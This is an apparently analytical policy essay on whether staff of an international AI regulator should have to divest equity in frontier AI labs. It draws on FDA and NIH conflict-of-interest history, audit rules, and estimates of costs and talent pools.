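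They also point out that the main professional body in the field does not require its authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of the researchers had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

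The founders presumably owned equity that regulation could affect, and readers should have been told. But Casper and colleagues do not accuse the twelve other people who signed the article of hiding ties. The case is good evidence of poor disclosure, but it does little to show that money changed anyone's mind.

Casper and colleagues also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which emphasised technical performance far more than user rights or ethics. Industry influence could explain some of that, but academics also want systems that work. A fair test would compare researchers with and without industry ties, though researchers without ties may be hard to find. Casper and colleagues cite other work in which a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them.

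### From consulting fees to lab equity

The sums in the FDA studies were tiny by the standards of Anthropic's staff. Lurie and colleagues report that the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. If the share price fell by 3%, someone at the dollar limit would lose $3,000, compared with $600,000 for the expert with $20 million of stock in the earlier example. Most committee members probably had even less than $3,000 at stake, because the economics paper *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* found that the meetings had little or no measurable effect on the share prices of the companies involved. The studies' weak results can't show that large holdings are safe, because the people studied had so little to gain or lose.

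Larger stakes probably cause more bias, but researchers have not shown how much more. Small benefits can apparently have large effects. The Incidental Economist describes a study of doctors who went on two free trips to learn about new drugs. Most said beforehand that the trips wouldn't influence them, yet their prescriptions for those drugs nearly tripled. Bias may therefore depend on gratitude and familiarity as well as on the amount of money, in which case a de minimis threshold would not prevent all of it.

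The advisory board result supports the same conclusion. The largest effect in Pham-Kanter's published summary came from sitting on a company's advisory board, a continuing role in which a person gets to know the company's staff and hears its side of the argument. Former lab employees have usually had that kind of relationship as well as the shares, which is a reason to combine divestment with a period of recusal from cases involving their former employer.

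Experts' own assurances that their financial interests don't affect their judgement are weak evidence. In a survey of trainee doctors cited by The Incidental Economist, more than 60% said that gifts could not influence them, but only 16% thought the same of their colleagues. If an AI agency asked applicants whether their shares would affect their judgement, nearly all would probably say no and believe it.

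The FDA is unlikely to provide better evidence, because committee members with financial conflicts now generally can't take part, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). An AI agency could collect its own evidence if it let some evaluators keep their shares for a while. It could have them judge the same old test results, with the developers' names attached, before and after selling their shares, and see whether their verdicts changed.

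## Would strict rules exclude most of the field's talent?

If lab equity can bias experts, and disclosure does little to correct the bias, an AI agency has good reason to make its experts sell their shares. The main objection is that the agency would then struggle to hire good experts. McComas et al. (2005) described a "shared pool" dilemma on scientific committees. The government and industry want the same people, so the strongest candidates often have ties to the companies under review.

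The dilemma may be worse in AI than in medicine. University doctors run many drug trials, so plenty of people outside the drug companies know how a trial works. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and they pay their experts partly in equity. Those who joined earliest have often learned the most and hold the most stock. An agency that turned them away might hire impartial evaluators who couldn't tell when a developer had chosen an easy test. Those evaluators might catch fewer problems than a biased expert who understood the model.

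This is a serious argument, but it assumes that people with equity would rather keep it than take the job.

### How many people would a ban affect?

There doesn't seem to be a public count of the people who could evaluate a frontier model, so any estimate is rough. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees have nothing to do with building or testing models. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, counted more than 500 openings at the company, including over 60 in AI research and engineering and 47 in security. If existing staff divide up in the same way, Anthropic has about 1,100 people in those two groups:

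5,300 × (107 ÷ 500) ≈ 1,100

This is probably too low, because other software engineers could also learn to test models. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on five to ten companies. If each had as many of these specialists as Anthropic, there would be 5,500 to 11,000 in total. To hire 300 of them, an agency would have to persuade about 3% to 5%.

Many other researchers work outside the labs. Nearly two-thirds of the 2024 papers that Bosten and Kleinberg studied had no author at a company. The share of individual researchers outside companies is probably higher, because a paper counted as industry work if even one author was at a company. But frontier developers keep much of their best work secret, so a count of papers misses some of the people who know most about training large models.

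Only five of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel work for large companies that develop AI. This suggests that a body that summarizes research can find most of its members outside such companies. The panel is weaker evidence about a regulator, which would need full-time staff who could check a developer's work.

The effect of a ban also depends on whether it covers people who hold equity now, people who have ever held it, or only those who refuse to sell. Suppose 1,000 qualified people are interested in working for the agency. The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much it matters who the ban covers.

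| Group | People | Hold lab equity now | Have ever held it | Refuse to sell, if a quarter of holders do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current technical staff at frontier developers | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Former staff | 150 | 100 | 150 | 25 |
| Academics and others with industry ties | 250 | 60 | 90 | 15 |
| People with no industry ties | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 640 | 140 |

A ban on everyone who had ever held lab equity would exclude 64% of these people. An order to sell would exclude 14%, or 28% if half of the holders refused. For the order to exclude most of the pool, about nine in ten holders would have to refuse:

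500 ÷ 560 ≈ 89%

Even if 80% of the pool held equity, 63% of the holders would have to refuse the terms for strict rules to exclude most of the pool. A smaller loss could still be serious. If only twenty people understood a new training method and all worked at one lab, the agency might fail to hire any of them.

### The drug-stock ban at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out medical research, once tried a broad ban on shares. After press reports and congressional hearings about NIH scientists' ties to drug companies, its director, Elias Zerhouni, announced new ethics rules on 1 February 2005. About 6,000 employees would have to give up all their stock in drug and biotechnology companies, according to KFF Health News' *Nominated NIEHS Director Raises Concerns Over NIH Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines*. Other staff, including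 secretaries and elevator operators, could keep up to $15,000 of stock in a company. The rules also banned staff from consulting for industry.

HHS's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements for Employees* (2005) reports that the government received more than 1,400 comments, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees. About 385 dealt with the stock ban. Many asked why it covered nearly everyone's spouse and children, and some who accepted that they had to sell asked for more time.

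James Battey, who ran the NIH's institute on deafness, said he would leave over the agency's new conflict-of-interest policy. He managed a family trust that held biomedical shares. The trust supported his elderly parents and was going to pay for the education of his two sons and five of their cousins. California Healthline's *Senior NIH Official Resigns, Citing New Conflict-Of-Interest Policy* called him the fourth prominent researcher to announce a departure since the new rules. David Schwartz, a doctor at Duke University whom Zerhouni had chosen to run another institute, postponed his arrival indefinitely.

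Zerhouni said the two cases showed the need for a "more selective approach" to stock, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Director Zerhouni Says He Will Seek Changes in New Conflict-of-Interest Rules*. Both men then agreed to serve. Zerhouni assured Battey that he could meet his obligations to his family, although Battey told the Los Angeles Times that he did not know how his finances would fit the new rules (*NIH Executive to Stay Despite New Conflict Rules*, 2005). Schwartz accepted a limit of about $15,000 on his biomedical stock and brought 23 colleagues with him from Duke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Physician, Once Hesitant, Agrees to Take NIH Post*.

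The final rule, in August 2005, applied the stock limit only to senior staff. MDedge put their number at about 200, or roughly 3% of the original 6,000. They had to sell any holdings above $15,000 in each affected company by the end of January 2006. The NIH could still order other employees to sell if their shares interfered with their work. The ban on consulting for drug companies stayed. *Ethics Rules Announcement* (Zerhouni, 2005), a memo to staff, explained that people with an important role in research decisions had to meet a higher standard.

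The NIH kept a strict rule for its leaders, and Schwartz took the job on terms at least as strict as the final rule's. Relaxing the rule for others mostly helped people with little power over drug companies. It also meant that the NIH had to hire more ethics staff and train employees to spot their own conflicts. Between a third and a half of employees still had to report their holdings.

### What the NIH's staff surveys showed

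*Federal Ethics Rules and Their Impacts on Recruiting and Retaining Federal Science* (Peña, Mineiro and Whelan, 2014) summarizes two surveys of NIH staff. About 8,000 employees, roughly half the workforce, responded to a 2006 survey. 56% thought the new ethics policies hurt recruitment, and 54% thought they hurt retention. Among scientists, the figures were 75% and 72%. But 73% of all respondents said the policies had made the NIH more credible to the public, and only 10% said they had harmed performance.

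Staff cared more about the limits on outside work than the limits on shares when they judged whether the rules were appropriate. This fits one of the departures, that of Lance Liotta, a cancer researcher who was leaving for George Mason University, which encourages its researchers to consult for companies. A rule on shares alone would not have stopped him from consulting.

In a 2010 study, Zinner and colleagues surveyed 564 NIH scientists and administrators, and 80% called the policies too restrictive. About 95% of respondents had joined the NIH before 2005. The survey therefore missed almost everyone who had left because of the rules, as well as everyone who had never applied. It also can't show how many people would have left anyway.

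The NIH itself had no good evidence that its ethics rules hurt recruitment or retention. Raynard Kington, its deputy director, said the agency would argue for weaker rules if it found objective evidence of this, "but we're not there yet", according to California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*. A few senior people had changed the stock rule by threatening to leave, long before anyone could measure its effects. An AI agency would face the same pressure if a famous researcher refused to join.

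The comparison with AI has limits. Most NIH scientists had presumably bought their drug stock as an investment, while AI lab staff earn their equity at work and often hold most of their wealth in it. But many NIH staff had to sell because of a rule introduced after they took the job, whereas an AI agency could tell recruits the terms before they applied.

### Could the US drug regulator find experts without conflicts?

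In 2007, the FDA paid a consulting firm to study whether it could replace committee members who needed waivers. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 members' expertise based on their experience, publications and citations. The 32 members with waivers had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the other 92. That gap equals about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications.

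However, members with larger financial interests did not score higher than members with smaller ones. The FDA could probably have excluded the members with the largest interests without losing its best experts. Even the largest interests were small by AI standards, since the median member with a waiver had $14,500 at stake.

The researchers then looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers at four meetings. In about 88 hours, they found 70 candidates with an average score of 0.54, well above that of the members with waivers. Thirty of the 70 had stated in published articles that they had no financial conflicts. In principle, those 30 were enough to replace the members in every field except pharmacology.

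Yet Ackerley and colleagues called the idea of a conflict-free panel "speculative". They had run the same search on the 17 current members, all of whom had known conflicts, and found a disclosed financial conflict for only 11. Three members had declared in print that they had none.

These figures allow a rough correction. The search found disclosed conflicts for 32 of the 70 candidates. If it caught 11 out of every 17 people with conflicts, the true number was about 49:

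32 ÷ (11 ÷ 17) ≈ 49

If 3 in 17 of those people had declared that they had no conflicts, they would account for about nine of the 30 declarations. That leaves 21 experts without conflicts for 17 seats, though not necessarily in the right fields. The researchers did not contact any of them. If a third had declined, only 14 would have remained, but the search lasted only two weeks, and a longer one might well have found others.

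However, consumer groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). "Easily" seems too strong, since nobody had asked the candidates, but the study also provides little evidence that such experts don't exist.

Congress limited the number of waivers from October 2007, and the FDA had trouble filling its committees. Vacancies reached 24% in the 2012 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, and Congress then removed the limits. The rules may not explain all the vacancies. In a 2008 report, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that FDA officials considered word of mouth the best way to recruit, and that wider outreach might have eased the shortage. Even in 2012, about three-quarters of the seats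 were filled. The loss of expertise may have mattered more than the vacancies, since Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 law.

The FDA still manages with few waivers. GAO examined the 17 most recent meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between 2018 and 2025. The FDA invited an average of 29 members to each, recused members 15 times and granted one financial waiver. The recusals came to about 3% of invitations:

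15 ÷ (17 × 29) ≈ 3%

This low figure shows that an agency can hold large expert meetings without routinely waiving its rules. Many experts may still have conflicts, and the figure would leave them out if the FDA didn't invite people it expected to exclude.

### What puts people off?

Peña and colleagues reviewed the research on ethics rules for the White House science office and interviewed 28 people, including ethics officials and current and former government employees. They found that claims about lost scientific talent rested mostly on anecdotes. Interviewees said most candidates with a financial conflict were willing to sell their holdings or recuse themselves. The harder cases included senior people from industry whose stock options were controlled by their start-ups, and temporary staff who planned to return to their employers.

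Both descriptions fit many AI researchers, so the willingness of ordinary government scientists is only partly reassuring. The interviewees also couldn't separate the effect of ethics rules from that of low pay and bureaucracy. For someone leaving a frontier developer, an order to sell shares would be only one of the drawbacks.

| Deterrent | Possible size for a lab employee | Does an order to sell cause it? |
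|---|---|---|
| Losing unvested equity | An average of $16 million in RSUs at Anthropic, though the typical loss may be much smaller | Usually not, because anyone who resigns loses it |
| Tax | $4.76 million on a $20 million gain at US federal rates | Partly, since much of it would fall due later |
| Selling at a bad time | A large loss or a large saving | Yes |
| Public disclosure | Loss of privacy | No, and people who keep their shares may face more of it |
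| Lower pay | At least $80,000 a year in salary, plus new equity grants | No |
| Limits on later work | A year or more away from some of the best jobs in the field | No |

Unvested equity is often the largest loss, but a researcher who left Anthropic to teach would lose it too. A strict rule makes a difference when the researcher could otherwise take a leave of absence and keep vesting. Most of the other losses depend on timing. A forced sale in August 2026 would have cost OpenAI staff a large gain, while one at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading would have spared its staff a fall in the share price.

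Pay is a more predictable cost. Fore reports that Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for "staff" software engineers, a senior grade. An Under-Secretary-General's gross base salary is $239,200, so the gap is:

$320,000 − $239,200 = $80,800

$405,000 − $239,200 = $165,800

The difference in take-home pay could be smaller, because UN staff generally pay no national income tax on their salaries and receive a cost-of-living supplement. But most evaluators would rank well below an Under-Secretary-General and earn less. The agency also couldn't match the new stock that a lab grants its staff each year.

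Limits on later employment might deter more people than an order to sell shares. Peña and colleagues cite reports from around 1990 that about three dozen senior NASA executives left within three years, many of them to escape new restrictions on their careers. These are old anecdotes, but the NIH survey also suggests that scientists care a great deal about outside work. Specialists with few possible employers, such as nuclear weapons designers, lose the most from such limits. An AI evaluator who could not work for any frontier developer for two years would be in a similar position.

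Slow hiring also drives candidates away. In the ten years before the government closed its Presidential Management Fellows scheme in 2025, on average half the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests that long waits led some of them to look elsewhere. It also warns that ethics offices may have to judge recruits' stock case by case, and that their decisions could change as projects change. A researcher might prefer a strict rule that makes clear, before they leave their job, whether they must sell their shares over a lenient one that could force them to sell a year later.

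### Can newly rich staff afford to serve?

A researcher who sells $5 million of stock at the market price gets its value in cash. They give up the chance of a further rise but also avoid the risk of a fall. Holding that much in one company is risky, and many financial advisers would recommend selling some of it anyway.

The cash could make a public salary easier to accept. Suppose a median Anthropic employee has $10 million in equity, and 37% of it is unvested RSUs, as in the company's staff pools as a whole. The employee forfeits the RSUs on leaving, sells the remaining $6.3 million once the lock-up allows, and pays 40% of it in tax. If the employee can safely spend 4% of what is left each year, the annual income is:

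$6,300,000 × 0.60 × 0.04 ≈ $151,000

That would cover most or all of the salary gap between an Anthropic engineer and an Under-Secretary-General. Some of the employee's options may be unvested, which would reduce the figure. A new hire with little vested equity would not get this help.

Many lab employees also believe their shares are worth far more than the market price. Someone with $1 million of stock who expects it to triple would see an order to sell as a loss of $2 million. So the people most willing to sell might be those with the least faith in their company's future. An agency could end up hiring lab staff who are more sceptical than the colleagues they leave behind, and the labs might distrust it as a result.

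Fore also reports that Anthropic has been asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Anthropic's leaders evidently worry that some staff care too much about the money. But losing the full value of their shares is a much harsher test than having to sell them at the market price.

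It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's listing will lead employees to leave. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day trading began, but no count of departures seems to be public. Jacob Coxon had resigned two months earlier, giving up unvested equity. The lock-up still covers most staff shares, so employees waiting to sell have little reason to leave before the company reports its 2026 results. Even if many leave then, they may start companies or retire instead of joining a regulator.

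### Would lenient rules bring in more people?

The US Tech Force lets its recruits keep their stock. By January 2026, more than 35,000 people had expressed interest, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the programme, argues that the government pays too much attention to the risks of hiring from industry and too little to the benefits. In an interview for Rogelberg's *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (2026), he said that former private-sector employees would not make purchasing decisions.

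Kupor's case is reasonable for jobs such as repairing the tax agency's old software, where a good engineer can do a lot of useful work without affecting their former employer. LawAI considers conflict rules a particular problem for the programme's managers, who have the most deferred pay to lose. If the government made them forfeit it, some would probably stay away.

However, the 35,000 expressions of interest don't show that lenient rules attracted people. The programme mainly seeks recruits early in their careers, many of whom may own no lab equity, and nobody tested a version with stricter rules. Keeping recruits out of purchasing decisions would be little use at an AI regulator, whose main work is testing models.

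Critics also point out that the government caused much of its own shortage. Max Stier, head of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, said the 2025 cuts had pushed out a disproportionate number of young, tech-savvy employees. The tax agency alone lost at least 2,000 technology staff through a resignation scheme, twice the Tech Force's initial hiring target. Stable jobs may do more to keep experts at an agency than letting them hold shares.

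### Which jobs need lab experience?

For some jobs, an AI agency would need people who had recently worked at a frontier developer, but it could find many of the skills it needs elsewhere.

| Job | Need for frontier lab experience | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who read training logs and code | High | National AI institutes, and university teams that train large models |
| Authors of standards for training and release | High for a few of them | Universities and safety engineering in other industries |
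| Evaluators who design tests for dangerous abilities | Mixed | Biology, cybersecurity and independent testing groups |
| Inspectors who count chips and check data centres | Low | Data-centre operators, electrical engineering and customs |
| Agency head | Useful, if senior staff lack it | Other regulators, science agencies and diplomacy |
| Lawyers, statisticians and ethics staff | Low | Their own professions |

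People without lab experience can still have conflicts of interest. A data-centre engineer may own Nvidia stock, and a biologist may have advised OpenAI. But such people are less likely to have most of their wealth in a single frontier developer, and the agency could usually find someone else if they refused to sell.

Evaluating AI models probably requires people with different expertise. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, perhaps better than an engineer who trained the model. The engineer is more likely to notice that the developer tested a weaker version than the one it plans to sell. A team of five might need only one person with the engineer's background.

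If that ratio held across 300 technical posts, the agency would need 60 people with recent lab experience, or about 1% of the lower estimate of 5,500 specialists. It would also have to keep replacing them, because someone who left a lab three years ago may not recognize the methods in a new training log.

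## Which rules would suit an international AI agency?

An agency that needed only about 60 people with recent lab experience could apply strict rules to them and fairly relaxed rules to most other staff. This is a good reason to set stricter rules for more powerful roles. The agency could instead ban all staff from holding shares in AI labs, or let everyone keep their shares and rely on disclosure and recusal.

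An AI agency's founding treaty might not set the agency's conflict-of-interest rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, leaves many operating details to later agreements, presumably including these rules, much as each country agreed its nuclear inspections separately with the IAEA. Belfield suggests that an AI agency could expand over time, as the IAEA did after starting with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Rules that suited an agency that only wrote reports would be too weak once it could block a model's release, unless they were tied to the agency's powers from the start.

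### A ban for everyone

Under a universal ban, everyone from the agency head to the payroll clerk would have to give up all equity in AI labs, and so would their spouses and minor children. Applicants would know the terms before they resigned from their current jobs. Ethics staff wouldn't have to work out whose duties affected which company, and nobody would have to sell shares when they changed posts.

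A ban on equity would exclude different people than a ban on industry ties. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that the panel's main expert committee exclude anyone who currently worked for a company or a government, or who earned significant consulting income from one. They would have admitted former employees, and they did not mention shares those people might still own. On those terms, a researcher could leave OpenAI on Friday with $20 million of its stock and join the committee on Monday, but a Google engineer who owned no stock could not join. A ban on lab equity would exclude the researcher and admit the engineer.

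A universal ban burdens people who have no power over the labs. The NIH had to retreat from a similar ban within months. Anyone whose shares were under a lock-up also couldn't comply. The agency could allow small holdings, extend deadlines and exempt staff who do no regulatory work, but its rules would then effectively vary by role. A universal ban makes more sense for an agency of thirty people, all of whom might see the test results.

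### Rules that tighten with the role

Financial auditing already bases its shareholding rules on a person's connection to the audit. US securities rules bar members of an audit team and their immediate families from any direct investment in the client, however small. The ban also covers the team's superiors and the other partners in the lead partner's office. A junior accountant in another city who does no work for the client may generally own its shares.

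An AI agency could adapt this approach as follows.

| Role | Lab equity | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Head and deputies | None | Public list of investments, and a two-year wait before joining a developer |
| Evaluators, inspectors and authors of standards | None, with time to sell | No part in decisions about developers until the sale is complete, and a one-year wait before joining a developer |
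| Advisers on decisions about companies | None, unless they appear only as witnesses | Public declaration |
| Authors of reports with no regulatory effect | Allowed | Public declaration, and recusal from passages about their own companies |
| Payroll, premises and other support staff | Allowed | Confidential declaration, and the inspectors' rules for anyone who can read developers' secrets |

However, job titles don't always reflect influence. An assistant who chooses which test results reach the panel may have more influence than some of its members. A contractor with $5 million of OpenAI stock could write most of a report that a lead evaluator with no shares signs. A famous recruit might ask the agency to call them an adviser so they could keep their shares.

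The agency could reduce these problems by classifying posts according to the work people do and the information they see, and by publishing the list. Each evaluation could list everyone who worked on it and their conflicts of interest. A famous recruit could still ask for special treatment, but the agency would find it harder to grant it quietly.

### Disclosure and recusal only

A March 2025 draft of the UN resolution on the AI panel required experts to disclose any interests that might affect their impartiality, but included little else about industry's role, according to Morse and colleagues.

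Two independent organizations that test AI models handle conflicts of interest in similar ways. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating it. METR, a nonprofit, says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

This design would let an agency hire quickly from the widest pool of experts. It works reasonably well for evaluators who can turn down a project and can't block a model's release. But a regulator has to examine every frontier developer, so recusal could keep an expert from doing most of the job.

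Disclosure and recusal alone are a poor choice for a regulator. The agency could have an evaluator without shares write a second assessment alongside the first, and the disclosure experiments suggest that this would help. But it would then need enough qualified people without shares to do all the work again, and if it could find them, it would have little reason to let the others keep their stock.

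### Auditors, evaluators and trustees

Illinois has written some independence rules for AI auditors into law. Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). From 2028, the act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. The audit report must list the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

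The Act does not define "financial interest". Its ban applies to the "third party" that the developer hires, which will usually be a firm. If a court read the ban narrowly, an employee with $1 million of Anthropic stock could help audit Anthropic as long as the audit report mentioned the conflict. An international agency should state that its rule covers individuals.

Even an auditor without shares in a developer may want the developer to hire it again. Apollo Research has a similar incentive because it generally asks its clients to pay market rates. It refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses free computing credits from the companies. An international agency could assign its own evaluators and pay them from public funds. It should also copy METR's rule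 on donations, because a gift of Anthropic stock would give the whole agency an interest in Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, goes further. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity in the company, receive no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The newest trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, so distinguished people are evidently willing to oversee a frontier developer without owning part of it. But the four trustees' backgrounds are in global health, national security, law and economics, so their appointments don't show that an agency could hire AI engineers on the same terms.

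Financial independence also doesn't guarantee power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company's listing, criticized the trust because stockholders could apparently overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents a stockholder supermajority's role as a safeguard for investors and says the required majority grows over time. An agency whose evaluators owned no shares in AI developers would still achieve little if its member governments could easily set aside their findings.

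Rules on shares address only one way an industry can influence its regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials and a few firms control most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption. For example, a former Anthropic evaluator who has sold every share may still think a weak test is adequate because everyone at Anthropic used it. Mixed teams are a better remedy for that problem than additional disclosure forms.

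The same paper points out that AI also threatens the incomes of powerful groups such as lawyers, health companies and universities. Experts from outside the labs may therefore have their own financial reasons to want AI slowed.

### Deadlines that match the lock-up

A fixed 90-day deadline makes little sense for someone who can't legally sell for a year. The agency could instead give staff 30 days to sell each batch of shares, starting when they are legally allowed to sell it. Staff would stay out of decisions about developers until they had sold the last batch.

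Recruits could give a broker written instructions to sell each batch as soon as possible. This would stop them from timing sales using what they learned at the agency. But a researcher who had just left Anthropic might know important secrets about its models, and would then have to wait until those were public or out of date before giving the instructions. US rules also require a waiting period before the first sale if the instructions are to protect the seller against insider trading charges.

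For private companies such as OpenAI, the deadline could be the next share sale the company organizes. OpenAI's last two known staff sales were about ten months apart, so an 18-month limit would probably include at least one. Someone who still owned shares after 18 months would have to move to a post with no power over developers or leave the agency.

### Should the agency compensate people who sell?

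An American who sells $21 million of stock with a $20 million gain owes $4.76 million in federal tax. If the agency hired 60 such people and paid the tax for all of them, the cost would be:

60 × $4,760,000 ≈ $286 million

Replacing lost RSUs could cost much more. At Anthropic's average of about $16 million per employee, replacing them for 60 people would cost $960 million. Taxpayers would reasonably object to giving millions to people who were already rich. Even after paying the tax, the person in this example would have more than $16 million.

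One argument for compensation is that the agency's own rule forces people to pay the tax early. But member governments could solve that problem by letting agency staff defer the tax, as the US does for its own officials. In the earlier example, deferring the tax for four years was worth about $780,000, much less than the full tax bill. The founding treaty would be the natural place for governments to promise this deferral.

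The case for replacing unvested equity is weaker, because researchers would also lose it if they left for a teaching job. The agency could offer a small grant, perhaps capped at a year's salary, to recruits with little vested stock, such as a junior researcher who left shortly before their first vesting date.

### Witnesses without a vote

Some experts will refuse to sell their shares, and a few of them may know things that nobody else does. The agency could still hear them as witnesses, as the European medicines regulator does.

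Morse and colleagues proposed two ways for the UN's AI panel to hear from industry. Companies would sit on a separate advisory council, and each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three people with industry ties. In a group of 15, those three would have a fifth of the votes, but the proposal has working groups decide by consensus, which could let any one of them block a finding. A norm of including every credible view would reduce that risk in a report. A regulator can't both approve and reject a model, so people with industry ties who advise it as witnesses shouldn't have a vote or a veto.

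### Index funds, chip makers and rivals

Ordinary index funds can now contain a lot of AI stock. Suppose that frontier developers, chip makers and cloud providers make up 30% of a fund, and that a new limit on training runs lowers all their share prices by 3%. Someone with $1 million in the fund would lose:

$1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.03 = $9,000

This $9,000 loss is twenty times the loss on a $15,000 direct holding, but it is less than 1% of the investment. The agency could therefore allow broad funds for most staff and ban those that specialize in AI or computing. It might also cap the AI portion of senior officials' funds, since an agency head with $10 million in the same fund would lose $90,000.

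Direct holdings in chip makers need stricter treatment. A limit on large training runs could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips no matter which lab had planned to use them, so Nvidia's shareholders may have a clearer interest in lenient standards than shareholders in any one lab. Cloud providers, which rent computers to developers, have a similar interest. The agency could publish an annual list of companies whose shares experts may not hold, as the US nuclear regulator does, and include the main suppliers of chips and computing.

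The list should apply to every decision, so that equity in any lab counts as a conflict whichever company is under review. This would go further than Apollo's published rule, which covers a financial interest in the organization Apollo is evaluating, and the Illinois ban, which concerns the developer that hires the auditor. Neither mentions stakes in rivals. The agency should also ban short positions, which would pay evaluators if a developer's shares fell.

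### Returning to a lab

A waiting period before evaluators can join a developer would weaken their incentive to please a future employer, but it may deter more recruits than requiring them to sell their shares would.

The agency could pay people while they wait. If 60 specialists each served for three years, about 20 would leave annually. Even if the agency paid every one of them an Under-Secretary-General's net base salary for a year, the cost would be modest:

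20 × $173,372 ≈ $3.5 million

A wait of one year for evaluators and two for the agency's leaders before they join a lab seems a reasonable starting point, though there is no good evidence on the right length. Many evaluators could earn far more at a lab, so paying them during that year would only partly offset the lost income. They could still teach or work for a national AI institute in the meantime.

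A waiting period is hard to enforce against someone who has already left the agency. US audit law addresses this problem by giving the new employer a reason to wait. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, for example, the audit firm generally can't audit that client for a year. An AI agency could refuse to process a developer's applications for a time if the developer hired one of the agency's evaluators too soon.

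### Governments that own part of a developer

A country's delegate may own no shares but represent a government that does. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump was asked in September why the government did not take shares in AI labs as it had in Intel, and replied, "I might." The government owns 10% of Intel. OpenAI had reportedly offered it a 5% stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

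At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If a safety ruling lowered the company's value by 3%, the US government would lose:

$62,500,000,000 × 0.03 ≈ $1.9 billion

That is small for the US government, which already has much larger economic and military interests in American AI. The stake would matter more because it would give the government a reason to favour one American company over another. A government with shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic could gain from strict treatment of Anthropic. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a regulator can become a threat by abusing its powers and through state coercion. A shareholder government on the agency's board would make that danger more serious.

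The *Corporate Conflicts of Interest Policy Procedure* of the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, says the regulator will take steps to avoid having a stake in the success of any company it regulates. An international AI agency could easily follow this useful principle itself, but it couldn't make its member governments sell their shares in AI developers. Excluding every government that holds such shares would also go too far, since it would rule out Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Alphabet and thousands of other companies.

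The agency could require governments to declare their stakes in AI developers. A government that owns more than 5% of a developer, or has special control rights over it, would have to abstain from decisions about that developer and its rivals. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, and without it the agency would have little to regulate. The agency could more realistically leave decisions about individual companies to professional staff and limit its governing board to budgets and general standards. Governments could still put pressure on the staff, but they couldn't vote directly on decisions that affect the value of their own shares.

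### Who checks, and what happens to people who break the rules?

An ethics office would need to check declarations against other records. Under US securities rules, the largest audit firms are expected to have automated systems that track partners' and managers' investments. An AI agency could require covered staff to let their brokers report every trade to a similar system.

Developers could supply much of the missing information. They know who holds their options and RSUs, and private developers also know who owns their shares. The agency could require each developer to confirm what it has granted to a named recruit and the recruit's spouse. This check would miss listed shares bought through a broker, so the agency would still need brokerage records.

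Ordinary ownership registers wouldn't help an agency find experts' shareholdings. SB 315 requires large, privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. An expert with $20 million of OpenAI stock would hold about one three-thousandth of the stake that requires listing.

The outside firm that reviews the declarations should have no AI developers as clients. A small independent committee could rule on disputed cases and publish its decisions without naming junior staff. The ethics office should not report to the manager who wants to hire the person under review.

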